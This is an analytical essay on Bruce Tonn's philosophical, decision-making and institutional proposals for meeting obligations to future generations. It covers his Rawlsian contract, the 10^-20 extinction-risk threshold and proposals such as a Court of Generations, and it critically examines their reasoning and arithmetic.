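# Bruce Tonn's proposals for institutions and decision frameworks serving future generations

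## What does Bruce Tonn think present people owe to future generations?

Bruce Tonn (born 1955) is an American policy scholar who has worked for four decades on what people alive now owe future generations, meaning everyone not yet born, even those who may live thousands of years from now. According to a biography from Smart Cities Connect, he studied civil engineering at Stanford and city and regional planning at Harvard, and took a doctorate in urban and regional planning at Northwestern. In the 1980s he worked at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research center in Tennessee, and he later taught at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville. He is president of Three3, a Knoxville non-profit known, according to Public Health Post's *Bruce Tonn*, for research on the health benefits of energy-efficiency programs in low-income homes. His writing on future generations is separate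 from this work, and much of it appears in the journal *Futures*, where he is an associate editor. His central texts are an article, *Philosophical, institutional, and decision making frameworks for meeting obligations to future generations* (2018), and a book, *Anticipation, Sustainability, Futures and Human Extinction* (2021).

Philosophers call this subject intergenerational justice. It poses a distinctive difficulty because present people can shape the circumstances and even the desires of their remote descendants, who can do nothing to them in return. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* entry calls this relationship "radically asymmetrical". Tonn approached the subject as a planner and looked to philosophy for a standard that a government could use to judge a policy.

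### 500-year problems

In 1986 Tonn coined the term "500-year planning" for the goals, practice and methods of dealing with environmental problems that pose serious risks over centuries. *Philosophical Aspects of 500-Year Planning* (Tonn, 1988) describes these problems as significant threats to the world's societies that develop over very long periods and involve large uncertainties. The figure of 500 years indicates a timescale more than a deadline, and by 2004 Tonn was writing about 1000-year planning instead.

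Tonn (2007), in *Futures sustainability*, gives the clearest examples, using a thousand-year horizon. Oil supplies may be manageable for the next ten years but gone within a thousand. Rising seas may not be devastating in fifty years, but over a thousand they would cover large parts of countries like Bangladesh if nobody slows global warming. Tropical forests lose only a fraction of their area each year, but the losses add up. For illustration (the rate is not Tonn's), a forest that loses half a percent of its remaining trees every year still has 95 percent of its original trees after a decade but only about 8 percent after five centuries. The oil example is the weakest, since it assumes that no substitute arrives in time. In each case, one year's damage looks tolerable but the accumulated damage does not, so a planner with a ten-year window never sees the problem. Tonn concludes that lengthening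 the horizon makes some actions more urgent.

Tonn thinks ordinary policy misses these obligations partly because of economics. Economists usually discount, which means they count a cost or benefit for less the later it arrives. At 3 percent a year, a billion dollars of damage 500 years from now counts for less than $400 today. Tonn objects that policies built this way discount moral obligations along with money. In 2007 he also described how pessimism can confirm itself. Nobody at the time had the technology to defend the Earth against an asteroid, so skeptics could argue for spending little on it, and with little spending the conditions for developing it might never arise.

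The rest of his answer concerns politics and psychology. In a keynote to planning students in Halifax, reported in Spacing's *Planning for the (very) long run*, Tonn blamed politicians too busy managing staff and basic obligations to think about the laws they pass, heavy public debt, and people's doubt that societies can control their future. In *Caring for Future Generations* (2020), he wrote that for many people "the future goes dark a few years into the future." He and two colleagues surveyed almost 600 people, most of them well educated and employed, and asked how many years they had in mind when someone talks about being more concerned about the future. The average answer was 14 years and the median was 10.

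Tonn concludes from that result that most people think about a future only if they expect to be in it, and that the human lifespan may have to reach 150 to 200 years before people can take long-range duties to heart. The survey doesn't support conclusions this strong, because it measured how people interpret the phrase "the future". Someone who takes it to mean the next ten years may still care what happens to a grandchild's grandchild. Tonn conceded in 2020 that researchers know very little about why, or how much, individuals care about future generations.

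### The contract of 1988

In his 1988 article, Tonn tries to say when a generation is meeting its obligations. He first asks who the beneficiaries are. A planner could treat future people as identifiable individuals, each with their own claim, or as groups whose members can be counted without knowing who they are, such as the people living in a river valley in 2500 or those among them exposed to a given poison. The choice matters because nobody can identify anyone who will be alive in 2500, but planners routinely estimate populations, if only roughly.

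He then considers two moral theories as a possible basis for these obligations. Under utilitarianism, people should produce the greatest total well-being. Social contract theory derives duties from terms that everyone affected would have reason to accept. Both theories have problems when applied over long periods, according to the publisher's description of the book *Obligations to Future Generations*. Utilitarianism can seem to recommend almost unlimited population growth, because more lives mean more total well-being even if each life is worse. Contracts ordinarily depend on each side giving something to the other, but future people can't give present people anything in return.

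Tonn chose the American philosopher John Rawls's version of the contract, set out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls asked readers to imagine an "original position" in which people choose the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will turn out to be. Tremmel (2013) stresses that the veil lets people choose principles without negotiating, because people who do not know their own position have nothing to bargain over. This matters a good deal for Tonn, because such a contract does not require reciprocity. If anyone behind the veil might turn out to live in 2500, the people of that time need no leverage over the present.

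Suppose a society could adopt a cheap source of energy that benefits everyone for 50 years and then leaks poison for the next 450. If a generation lasts 25 years, two generations benefit and the next eighteen are harmed. Someone with an equal chance of belonging to any of these twenty generations would have a 90 percent chance of being harmed. Rawls's parties would refuse the energy source regardless of the odds, because they judge a choice by the worst position they might occupy.

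Tonn's contract reaches much further than Rawls's. Rawls kept his parties ignorant of which generation they belonged to, but he dismissed the idea of making all members of all generations parties to the contract as stretching fantasy too far, according to *Justice and Future Generations*, an article in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*. For Rawls, the original position was a way of reasoning that anyone could adopt at any time. Tonn's contract guarantees the possibility of existence for all potential individuals and limits the risks that populations may have to endure because their ancestors abused the environment. Tonn offers these terms as rational criteria for 500-year planning, so that a planner could ask of any policy whether it threatens to cause human extinction and whether it pushes the inherited risk above the limit.

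The second term of the contract covers current populations as well as future ones. People alive today also descend from earlier generations and live with hazards they did not choose, so the contract entitles them to the same protection they owe future generations.

### Who could complain?

Potential people vastly outnumber the people who could ever live. Every conception excludes the other children the parents might have had that month, so no policy could bring every potential person into existence. Also, if the parties behind the veil of ignorance are potential people who would each like to be born, they have a reason to vote for as many births as the planet can support, which is the same result critics object to in utilitarianism.

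A more charitable reading emphasizes the word "possibility". On this reading, the contract forbids any generation to prevent all later people from existing, as human extinction would, but it doesn't promise anyone a life. Tonn's wording allows this interpretation, and his later views fit it. In 2007 he listed managing population growth among the tasks for a 1000-year plan, which would be strange if he thought every potential person had a claim to be born. But this interpretation turns a guarantee to individuals into a rule about keeping the species going, and it is no longer clear whom a generation would wrong by breaking that rule.

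The limit on risk faces a different difficulty, the non-identity problem. The British philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated it in the early 1980s with a case retold in the Intergenerational Justice Review (2019). A 14-year-old girl is deciding whether to conceive a child now. If she waits until she is grown up, she can give a child a better start, but it will be a different child. If she has a child now, it will get a bad start in life. But as long as its life is worth living, that child cannot say she made it worse off, because it would never have existed if she had waited.

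Environmental policy affects who is born across whole populations. A decision to run a country on coal or on nuclear reactors changes where people work, whom they meet and when they conceive. After a few centuries, everyone alive may be someone who would not have existed under the other choice. People living beside leaking nuclear waste in 2500 might therefore never have been born without the decision that put it there, so it is hard to say in what sense their ancestors harmed them.

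The best reply available to Tonn starts from the veil of ignorance. A party who does not know who she will be cannot compare how policies would affect her in particular. She can only ask what dangers she will face, whoever she turns out to be, and she has good reason to cap them. The duty then protects whoever lives in a given century, and a generation that exceeds the cap has failed in that duty even if no single descendant would have been better off otherwise. Kristian Skagen Ekeli identifies something the cap could protect. He grants that nobody can predict what resources future people will need, because nobody can predict their science and technology, but it is reasonable to assume that they will have the same basic bodily needs as people today. He therefore argues that the living are responsible for avoidable damage to the resources those needs depend on.

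This reply is only partly Tonn's own. He raised the choice between individuals and countable groups, and he framed the limits on risk in terms of populations, as the reply requires. He also knows Parfit's work, since his 2018 article cites Parfit's 1984 book. But the summary he published with the 1988 article does not mention non-identity, and combining the veil with Ekeli's point about bodily needs is a defense made on his behalf. That defense also supports only half of the contract, because a cap on risk protects whoever exists in the future but gives no reason why anyone should exist.

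### From environmental hazards to human extinction

Tonn later found such a reason outside the contract. Tonn (2002), in *Distant futures and the environment*, argued from the interests of "Earth-life", his term for all life that began on this planet. The argument runs as follows:

1. Humans have a duty to keep Earth-life going for the very long term, including after this planet can no longer support it.
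2. Meeting that obligation takes intelligence, and at present only humans may have enough of it.
3. If humans die out, the chances are poor that another species with the necessary intelligence will evolve.
4. A catastrophic die-off of species would lead to human extinction.
5. Humanity must therefore prevent such a die-off.

Tonn labels most of these as assumptions. The fourth is an empirical claim that he held less firmly by 2007, when he wrote that mass extinction threatens humans "if one believes" that they would die out with the other species. The first departs most from the argument based on Rawls's veil, in which the parties would protect forests and insects because people depend on them. In 2002 Tonn adds that other life also depends on people, so humans must survive partly to help it leave Earth before the sun destroys the planet. He guesses that just finding another habitable world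 could take from several thousand to hundreds of thousands of years.

Tonn uses probabilities to consider whether Earth-life would do better without humans, who are now driving so many other species to extinction. Let *p* be the chance that humans avoid extinction and get life off the planet, *q* the chance that a new intelligent species evolves if they fail, and *r* the chance that this new species then succeeds. Human extinction would improve Earth-life's chances only if *q* × *r* is greater than *p*. Tonn sees no good reason to think *r* differs much from *p*, because a new species could be better or worse than humans. If *r* equals *p*, *q* × *r* is smaller than *p*, because *q* is less than one.

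The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends entirely on the equality. If humans have a 1 percent chance, a successor species would have a 20 percent chance, and that species has a 10 percent chance of evolving, then extinction gives the better odds, 2 percent to 1 percent. Tonn's complaints about human short-sightedness are evidence that *p* is low, but not evidence about *r*. He accepts the possible implication, writing that if humans cannot change their behavior, it would be better for Earth-life if they went extinct sooner rather than later. A duty to preserve humanity only because it is useful to other life is therefore conditional in a way that the 1988 contract was not.

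In *Preventing the Next Mass Extinction* (2009), Tonn took a framework for judging human extinction and premature human deaths from environmental risks and extended it to the loss of other species. Tonn and Stiefel (2014) asked in *Human extinction risk and uncertainty* under what conditions humanity ought to act to reduce its own extinction risk. In the 2021 book, according to its publisher's summary, Tonn wants governments to assess all threats to human existence jointly, instead of treating climate change and pandemics separately. In times of great peril, he would put policy for the future ahead of the day-to-day business of people alive now.

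### The twelve perpetual obligations

The 2021 book also replaces the two terms of the old contract with twelve "perpetual obligations", duties that bind every generation. Tonn's co-author Dori Stiefel presented them to a workshop on natural hazards as a guardrail for planning from 2025 to 2525. The numbers below follow the order in Stiefel (2025), in *500-Year Planning*, and the groups reflect what each duty protects.

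| What the duty protects | Obligations |
|---|---|
| Life | Prevent the risk of human extinction (1) and of total extinction (2); work continuously to reduce the risk of death (5) |
| Working societies | Leave behind sustainable societies (3) and sustainable systems of production (4) |
| The character of nature and humanity | Preserve the essence of nature (6) and of the human species (7) |
| Choice and knowledge | Maintain options for future generations (8); preserve knowledge (9); support the creation of new knowledge (10) |
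| Good decisions in the present | Minimize regrets (11); fully inform current generations (12) |

Much of the list continues Tonn's earlier arguments. The first, second and fifth duties share the contract's concern with existence and inherited risk. The duties about production, options and knowledge match a worry from 2007, when he imagined a handful of humans living in relative bliss on a green Earth but unable ever to leave it, because their ancestors had burned all the concentrated fuel or catastrophes had wiped out their science. He thought humanity had about a thousand years to build sustainable societies before its technological civilization would probably collapse.

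To preserve the "essence" of nature, Tonn wanted to keep functioning regions of living things, whatever species they came to contain. In 2007 he rejected preserving every ecosystem unchanged as impossible and even harmful, because species have to keep evolving if life is to cope with drifting continents and changing climates.

The essence of the human species is harder to define. In 2007 he used "Homo sapiens" to cover any successor species, including "transhumans", people so altered by technology that they may no longer count as the same species. He cared less about whether humans evolved or engineered themselves into other forms than about intelligent life surviving. He also wanted people to live much longer. So the essence is probably not a particular body or a natural lifespan, unless he changed his mind in between. Intelligence and foresight are more likely candidates, since he relies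 on them so much elsewhere, but then the seventh duty adds little to the first. If it protects something more, such as human emotions or family ties, it would rule out some of the futures he welcomed in 2007.

Tonn's twelve duties to future generations include fully informing current generations, and his earlier work suggests why. Only living people can carry out the other eleven duties, and he argued in 2007 that people must understand the scale of such responsibilities before they can accept them. He wanted everyone to have ready access to data about their own region and the long-range projects under way there. The duty to minimize regrets also concerns how living people make decisions. In decision theory, regret is the gap between the result of a choice and the result the best available choice would have produced. A cautious decision-maker picks the option whose largest possible regret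 is smallest.

The twelve duties will sometimes conflict, as they would if a physics laboratory proposed to smash heavy atomic nuclei together at energies nobody has tried. In 2007 Tonn listed, among fears about science, the fear that a high-energy experiment might warp space-time badly enough to destroy the Earth, and his 2018 article cites a paper by physicists on whether such colliders could do it. The tenth duty favors running the experiment because it would produce new knowledge. The first and second count against it if there is any chance that the fear is justified. Giving survival absolute priority does not resolve the conflict, because Tonn thinks that life will need far more science than it has now to outlast the sun, and a civilization that refused every experiment with a conceivable risk would probably never acquire it. The laboratory therefore needs to know how small the chance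 of catastrophe must be before it may go ahead. In *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction* (2009), Tonn derived a figure for this threshold from three criteria he named fairness, unfinished business and maintaining options.

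## How would Tonn decide when a risk of extinction demands action?

Tonn's threshold is 10⁻²⁰, or one chance in a hundred billion billion. In a 2009 article, he turned three qualitative duties to future generations into numerical limits on the risk of human extinction, and every limit was at or below that figure. He called it "a very stringent standard". The article's abstract doesn't give a time period for the threshold. A limit of 10⁻²⁰ over a thousand years is a thousand times stricter than the same limit over one year, so anyone comparing a risk with the threshold has to state the period they are assuming.

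The fairness criterion clearly builds on the 1988 contract, which capped the risks a population may inherit from its ancestors. The phrase "unfinished business" recalls the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's suggestion that early extinction would be unfortunate because humanity would leave important business undone. *Unfinished Business*, an article on Bennett's idea, contrasts it with the view that extinction is bad because of all the welfare later people would have enjoyed. Tonn considers getting life off the planet before the sun destroys it the most likely candidate for such business. On maintaining options, *Medicine, Futures, and the Prevention of Human Extinction* (Tonn and Tonn, 2025) describes a duty to leave future generations free "to explore their own paths through time and space".

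If that is what Tonn means by unfinished business, the criterion could stop applying once people had settled another planetary system. The other two duties would still apply.

### How a limit gets this small

A calculation about particle colliders shows how ordinary safety rules can lead to numbers like Tonn's. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, by the physicist Adrian Kent (2003), examined the safety case for a heavy-ion collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Some people feared that the collider might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would fuse with ordinary nuclei in a runaway reaction and consume the Earth. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think this impossible. They also used the survival of the Moon and the stars, which cosmic rays have bombarded for billions of years, to calculate upper limits on the risk.

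One team's main upper limit on the risk was 2 × 10⁻⁸ over the collider's ten-year life, which the team called safe. Kent multiplied that limit by the world's six billion people and got 120 expected deaths. He thought it clear that no government would have authorized the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people. Another team had said that a limit of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the remark after Kent criticized it.

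He then worked out what a consistent policy would require:

1. British guidelines for nuclear waste told operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it fell below 10⁻⁶ a year. The accidents in question would typically kill about five people.
2. A catastrophe that killed everyone would cause roughly a billion times as many deaths, so its probability should be at least a billion times lower. That gives 10⁻¹⁵ a year.
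3. If ten billion people at a time, each living a hundred years, could inhabit the Earth for another billion years, extinction would also prevent about 10¹⁷ future lives. That is ten million times the number alive at once, and it lowers the limit to 10⁻²² a year.

Kent thinks an acceptable risk should lie far below these figures. If Tonn's 10⁻²⁰ is a yearly limit, it falls between them. If it covers a thousand years, it equals 10⁻²³ a year, stricter than both. So Tonn's number is not eccentric, at least for someone who counts future lives the same as present ones and accepts a guess about how many there could be. The third step depends heavily on that guess, and Kent offers it only as a starting point for discussion. He also doubts that people would ever agree on a cut-off such as 10⁻²⁰.

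Kent's limit, though, applies to laboratory experiments, which can be cancelled, while Tonn's applies to the total risk of human extinction, some of which nobody can prevent. Kent puts the yearly chance that an asteroid wipes out humanity at about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹. Even the lower figure is a hundred billion times Tonn's limit of 10⁻²⁰, so if that limit is yearly, every generation of humans has lived with a risk above it.

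Kent rejects the argument, made by some people involved in collider policy, that a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. An industry that killed 10,000 people a year could hardly excuse itself by pointing out that far more die of natural causes. His reply also supports Tonn, because an existing danger doesn't justify adding to it. But the present generation still couldn't meet Tonn's standard of 10⁻²⁰, so at most people have a duty to move toward it.

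Tonn's statements on compliance are hard to reconcile with the asteroid figure. In *Preventing the Next Mass Extinction*, also from 2009, he wrote that humanity meets its ethical standards for human extinction "by chance, not by design". In the same abstract, he acknowledged that much work remained before anyone could estimate the probability of massive losses of life over a thousand years. Without such estimates, he had little basis for saying that humanity met such a strict standard. In 2014, Tonn and Stiefel wrote that many people agree the risk is "high and intolerable".

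### Lower and upper probabilities

Kent insisted that the collider figures were limits, not estimates, since the evidence was equally consistent with a true risk of zero. An honest report would therefore give two numbers, zero and 2 × 10⁻⁸. These are lower and upper probabilities, which give a range when the evidence does not support a single figure. Tonn draws on the tradition of using such ranges in his 2018 article, citing the theorists Arthur Dempster, Glenn Shafer and Peter Walley.

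The lower probability of an event is the degree to which the evidence supports it. The upper probability is one minus the support for its *not* happening. Suppose the evidence gives 0.99 support to humanity surviving the next thousand years and 0.0001 to its dying out, leaving 0.0099 assigned to neither. The lower probability of extinction is then 0.0001, and the upper is 1 − 0.99, or 0.01. An assessor who had to give a single probability would need to divide the unassigned 0.0099 between the two outcomes without evidence for how to split it.

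Extinction suits this treatment. As ÓhÉigeartaigh points out in *Extinction of the human species*, it would take events that are either historically very improbable or entirely unprecedented, which leaves deep uncertainty about how likely it is. For example, Tonn and Tonn argue that humanity will surely die out if global fertility drops below 2.1 children per woman and never rebounds. Fertility was about 2.2 in 2024. The risk depends on whether it would ever rebound after such a drop, and no historical record can supply a probability for that.

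The same case shows a weakness in a thousand-year horizon. If women averaged 1.6 children, each generation would be about three-quarters the size of the last. After a thousand years, or forty generations of 25 years each, a population of eight billion would have fallen to about 150,000. Humanity would be on course to disappear, but a panel asked only about extinction within a thousand years could truthfully put the risk from this trend near zero.

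Assessors need a method for producing the bounds. Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks*, complained that no existing estimate of extinction risk came from a rigorous method, and compared seven candidates. The simplest is to ask experts for a number. A variant first gives them extinction scenarios as anchors. In two Bayesian methods, assessors revise probabilities as evidence comes in, using either the evidence as a whole or a network of linked events. Evidential reasoning with imprecise probabilities is the natural source of lower and upper bounds. The last two methods are more experimental. Analysts could scan for emerging trends and model how these influence one another, or use heavy computation to model many possible worlds.

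Tonn and Stiefel judged the methods on criteria including effort, transparency, credibility with policymakers and accuracy in other contexts. No forecaster will ever have a track record on human extinction, so accuracy can only be checked in other contexts. Tonn and Stiefel recommend combining the methods, which is sensible because a network can represent chains of causes that an expert might overlook when asked for a single number. But if the methods rely on the same experts, agreement among them would be weak evidence that their estimates are right.

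No combination will get close to 10⁻²⁰. Seth Baum (2015), in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, notes that physicists may underestimate collider risks by neglecting the chance that their analysis is wrong. Suppose a safety argument has a one-in-a-million chance of containing a fatal error, and that, given such an error, the experiment would have a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the Earth. This alone adds a risk of 10⁻¹², which is a hundred million times Tonn's limit. An assessor could therefore know that a risk is above the limit but could almost never show that it is below.

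### From bounds to action

If almost everything exceeds the limit, a government needs some way to decide how hard to try. In 2014, Tonn and Stiefel proposed a framework that combines patterns of lower and upper probabilities over a thousand years with three philosophical perspectives (no regrets, fairness and maintain options) and six levels of action. "No regrets" replaces "unfinished business", which was used in 2009. The levels range from doing nothing at Level I to an extreme war footing at Level VI, where societies organize their economies around reducing the risk of extinction. Baum describes the scale as one of sacrifice, with greater risks calling for greater sacrifices, and the four levels in between presumably involve progressively more.

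In an illustrative case with the bounds from the evidence example above, a panel puts the risk of extinction over the next thousand years between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻². If the yearly risk *h* is constant, the risk over the whole period is 1 − (1 − *h*)¹⁰⁰⁰. For small risks this is close to 1000 × *h*, so dividing the thousand-year risk by 1000 gives approximately the yearly risk.

| | Lower bound | Upper bound |
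|---|---|---|
| Risk over 1,000 years | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² |
| Risk per year | about 10⁻⁷ | about 10⁻⁵ |
| Multiple of a limit of 10⁻²⁰ per year | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ |
| Multiple of a limit of 10⁻²⁰ per 1,000 years | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁸ |

Both bounds exceed the limit whichever time unit is used, so the panel's uncertainty doesn't affect whether humanity should act. It may still affect how much humanity should do, and the three perspectives conflict on that question.

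"No regrets" has two common meanings. One is the cautious rule of minimizing the largest possible regret. If a program costs a tenth of a society's income, the society loses that tenth by funding it needlessly, but loses everything by neglecting it when it would have saved them. The rule therefore favors the program whether the upper bound is 10⁻² or 10⁻¹², because the rule ignores probability. That points toward Level VI for almost any threat. In climate policy, however, a "no-regrets" measure is one worth taking even if the danger turns out to be unreal, such as insulating houses. In that sense, the perspective supports only cheap and useful steps, perhaps Level II. Tonn's later duty to minimize regrets fits the first meaning better.

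Judging fairness involves comparing what people inherit with what they pass on. The risk in the example, 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ a year, is 100 to 10,000 times Kent's lower figure for asteroids. If human activity accounts for most of the difference, the people who benefit from that activity owe their descendants a serious effort to bring the risk back down. This rules out Level I and probably Level II.

The duty to maintain options is a reason to act, because extinction would end every option. It is also a reason not to stay at Level VI any longer than necessary, because an economy on a war footing for centuries would use up resources and restrict freedoms that later people might want. On balance, Level III or IV seems about right for the example, though this is a judgment, and the bounds do not determine which of the two to choose.

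### Does the threshold do any work?

If the illustrative risk were a million times smaller, with bounds of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁸ over a thousand years, both bounds would still exceed the 10⁻²⁰ threshold by a factor of at least ten billion. The threshold therefore does not distinguish a risk that might justify a war economy from one that might justify a small research budget. A society that had cut its risk a millionfold would still exceed the threshold, so it would have no signal to stop.

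The obvious reply is to use the six levels. A government could put the first case at Level IV and the second at Level II, and move to lower levels as the bounds fell. This ranks the risks, but the ranking depends on the boundaries between levels. Those boundaries need their own justification because they can't come from 10⁻²⁰, which lies far below all of them.

To decide where to spend, a government also needs to know how much each program would reduce the risk of extinction, which can't be worked out from the bounds on the risk alone. Suppose an expensive program could reduce a threat with a probability of 10⁻² by 1 percent, and the same money could halve another threat with a probability of 10⁻³. The first program would lower the chance of extinction by 10⁻⁴ and the second by 5 × 10⁻⁴, so the government should fund the second, even though the first threat is ten times larger. When to stop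 spending likewise depends on how much the next million dollars would reduce the risk, compared with what it could achieve elsewhere.

Baum responds to the framework more practically, arguing for starting with the actions that require the least sacrifice. Most of the catastrophes he surveys could happen soon, so preventing them also benefits people alive now, and many precautions bring other gains, such as better public health. He concedes that measures demanding more sacrifice, like giving up a technology, may be justifiable only for the sake of the far future. It will be hard to persuade people to accept these measures. Baum cites a study in which people discounted lives saved a century later at 8 percent a year, which makes one life today count as much as about 2,200 lives then. Tonn and Tonn acknowledge that people fear losing income for the sake of strangers in a time they cannot imagine,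 and suggest comparing such sacrifices to the concessions aging patients make to stay healthy.

The threshold works better in the kind of case Kent considered. When a laboratory proposes work that would create a new and avoidable danger, the decision is yes or no, and a very low limit puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. Even there the limit would need to be relaxed, because an argument that may contain an error can't establish that a risk is as low as 10⁻²⁰. Kent accepted that a policy nobody could apply consistently would have to change, though he wanted to see specific examples first.

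### What the later work adds

Tonn's 2018 article cites the 2009, 2013 and 2014 studies and, as its title indicates, covers decision making together with philosophy and institutions. Chapter 7 of his 2021 book, "Frameworks and tools for actions-oriented futures policy making", comes between the chapter on the twelve perpetual obligations and the one on institutions.

The book demands that governments assess all existential threats jointly, which can change the level of action the method recommends. If a hundred independent threats each carried a risk of 10⁻⁴ over a thousand years, their combined risk would be about 10⁻². A hundred agencies assessing one threat each might all choose Level II, while a single body assessing the total would choose a higher level. One threat can also make another more dangerous. Tonn argued in 2007 that few if any dangers could kill everyone on their own, and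 that the real concern was an unlikely sequence of them. For example, survivors of a nuclear war might lack the hospitals and laboratories to contain a plague. An assessor who studied the war and the plague separately could correctly report that neither would cause extinction, but miss the risk that the two together would.

Tonn (2021) proposes putting the future first "in times of great peril", which requires some test for when such a time has begun. The 2009 threshold, a yearly limit of 10⁻²⁰ on extinction risk, is too low for this purpose. Asteroids alone put humanity permanently over it, so the emergency would never end, and schools and roads would be put off indefinitely. The trigger has to be a much higher level of risk, and somebody needs the authority to declare that the world has reached it.

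## Which institutions does Tonn propose, and how would they work?

Tonn has been designing bodies that might hold this kind of authority since 1991, when he proposed a US court for future generations. By 2021 he was proposing a worldwide system instead of a single court. Any such body needs members, a way to bring matters before it, the power to decide them and a way to make governments comply. Summaries of Tonn's designs give their purposes but often omit these details.

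### The Court of Generations

In *The court of generations* (1991), Tonn proposed creating his court through an amendment to the US Constitution. Congress normally has to pass an amendment by two-thirds of each house, and three-quarters of the states then have to ratify it. An amendment is as hard to repeal as to pass, while a new Congress can undo an ordinary law by majority vote. This durability fits Tonn's later view that a change of government should not reverse a long-term commitment.

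An amendment could also give someone alive today the right to sue on behalf of future generations. US federal courts generally hear a case only if the person bringing it has suffered a concrete injury or is about to, and nobody who will live in 2500 can meet that condition. The amendment might give the right to a public guardian, to state governments or to any citizen. A guardian appointed by the president would probably bring few cases against the president's own policies, while a right open to every citizen could bring the court more cases than it could handle.

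Tonn returned to the court in 2007, listing it as one possible experiment with the American political system. He didn't specify there who would sit on it, who could bring a case or what would happen if Congress ignored a ruling. Enforcement would be especially difficult for the 500-year problems he worries about, because much of the damage comes from inaction, as when nobody pays to move leaking waste away from a river. A court can stop a harmful project by declaring it illegal, but judges find it much harder to make a legislature act.

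### Future-oriented government and the care of waste

*A design for future-oriented government* (1996) addressed government as a whole. *Playable Policy Design*, an article about a role-playing game on governance, cites it and the court proposal as work on orienting governance to the future. This report has not established the design's offices, procedures or means of enforcement, but Tonn wrote in 2007 that any national government must practice foresight, contribute to thousand-year plans and keep its own policies in line with them.

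Tonn thinks this is a higher standard than ordinary legitimacy, which roughly means that inhabitants accept their government. A popular government could still destroy irreplaceable ecosystems, or spend so much on its military that it neglects public health. He wrote that replacing such governments would be in the best interests of Earth-life.

Tonn took up a narrower problem in *Institutional designs for long-term stewardship of nuclear and hazardous waste sites* (2001). The US Department of Energy was then planning how to look after contaminated sites from the nuclear weapons program, few of which could be cleaned well enough for unrestricted use. Tonn evaluated six kinds of institution that might manage these sites. *The role of long-term planning in nuclear waste governance* (2018) names two, a non-profit stewardship organization and local community organizations, but does not report how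 he rated either or identify the other four.

These two would probably fail in different ways. A non-profit with its own endowment could keep working if Congress cut the budget, but its trustees might live far from the site and lose interest. Residents have the best reason to keep watching, since they drink the water. But a poor town may be unable to afford monitoring wells, and it may play down a leak to protect house prices. In either case, someone else would need the power to make the steward act, or to replace it.

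Even the early stages of nuclear waste disposal take a long time. According to *The role of long-term planning in nuclear waste governance*, Finland was the first country to license a specific disposal site for high-level waste, and it expects to close the repository only in the 2120s. German planners want a closed repository to stay safe for a million years. Because knowledge and preferences will change during that time, the article recommends that a stewardship body employ its own team of professionals who can work across science, policy and the economy.

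### Thousand-year plans

*Integrated 1000-year planning* (2004) covered the whole planet. In 2007, Tonn drew on it to list 14 components of such a plan. Several concern biodiversity, land, oceans, fresh water and greenhouse gases. Others would manage population growth, direct new settlements to places that can support them, supply clean energy and deal with nuclear and hazardous waste. The plan would also guard against massive loss of life, threats from space and other extreme risks such as runaway nanotechnology. It would protect scientific knowledge and extend the human presence in space.

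Each component has to fit the others. A country that wanted to replace coal with fuel crops, for example, would have to check that policy against the plans for farmland, water and forests. Tonn wants carrying capacity and access to water and farmland to matter more than historical accident in determining where people live. Towns would still plan their own schools and roads, in line with the larger plan where it applied. He thought at least a fifth of the US workforce, more than 30 million people today, could end up supporting the effort.

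Planners would also need a way to decide when to do more. In 2007, Tonn gave the example of a one-in-10-billion limit on the risk of human extinction at any time. People would devote more resources to the plan when the risk exceeded the limit and fewer when it didn't. That limit is ten billion times looser than the 10⁻²⁰ he derived two years later, if both cover the same period. But if the 2007 limit is yearly, Kent's estimates would still put the risk from asteroids alone above it, so the plan would always call for more resources.

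Tonn didn't say who would do the planning, and he ended the 2007 article by asking which institutions could handle thousand-year planning. The question is hard to put off because whoever directed settlement and energy use across the planet would have enormous power over people alive now.

### The House of Lords as guardian

In *House of Lords* (2006), subtitled "Guardians of future generations", Tonn turned to an existing chamber, the upper house of the British Parliament. Its members do not have to win elections, and most hold their seats for life. The Lords also considers bills as a normal part of lawmaking, so nobody would have to sue on behalf of people not yet born.

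The House of Lords' existing powers would make it a weak guardian. It can revise bills and delay most of them for about a year, but the elected House of Commons can then pass them anyway. A year's delay might embarrass a government into changing a bad bill, but it would do little about a danger that no bill addresses. The Lords also cannot force the Commons to spend money. The proposal's title does not indicate whether Tonn wanted to change the chamber's membership or strengthen its powers. A real veto would make the Lords a better guardian, but voters would have no way to remove the unelected members who used it.

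### Governments as experiments

By 2007 Tonn had concluded that nobody knows which kind of government best protects the distant future. He proposed treating every national government as an experiment, with many different systems running at once. Some could be new, such as "non-spatial governments", an idea he had developed with David Feldman in 1995. Others could modify an existing system, as the Court of Generations would. He compared this variety to biological evolution, in which life survived because it took many forms.

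He then worked out how long a proper test would take:

1. Suppose there are 100 political systems to test, and each needs 100 trials. That makes 10,000 trials.
2. Each trial takes 300 years, because a system must last that long before anyone can call it a success.
3. The world has about 200 countries, so it can run about 200 trials at a time.
4. The whole program therefore needs 50 rounds of 300 years, or 15,000 years.

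Tonn gave humanity a thousand years to become sustainable. That would allow only three full rounds, or 600 trials, enough to test six systems instead of a hundred. The results would also be hard to interpret. Countries trade with, copy and invade one another, so a system might fail because of its neighbors. Tonn accepted that the full program was impossible and concluded that countries should start trying new models immediately.

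Tonn wrote that failed experiments "need to be stopped" but did not say who would stop them. Sovereignty ordinarily protects governments from such interference, and he wanted people to stop treating it as fixed. In 2011 he published an article whose title asks whether intervention in countries with unsustainable energy policies is ever justifiable. A standard that lets outsiders replace a government for the sake of people in 2500 would be easy to abuse, since a powerful state could cite it against any rival that burned coal. At a minimum, an impartial body would have to decide which governments had failed.

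### Three bodies for the whole world

Tonn's global system, which he set out in 2018 and 2021, has three parts. National anticipatory institutions would look for long-term threats in each country. The InterGenerational Panel on Perpetual Obligations would address the twelve duties, and the World Court of Generations would protect the interests of future generations globally. Judging by their names, the national bodies would identify dangers, the panel would relate them to the duties, and the court would decide whether someone had failed in a duty.

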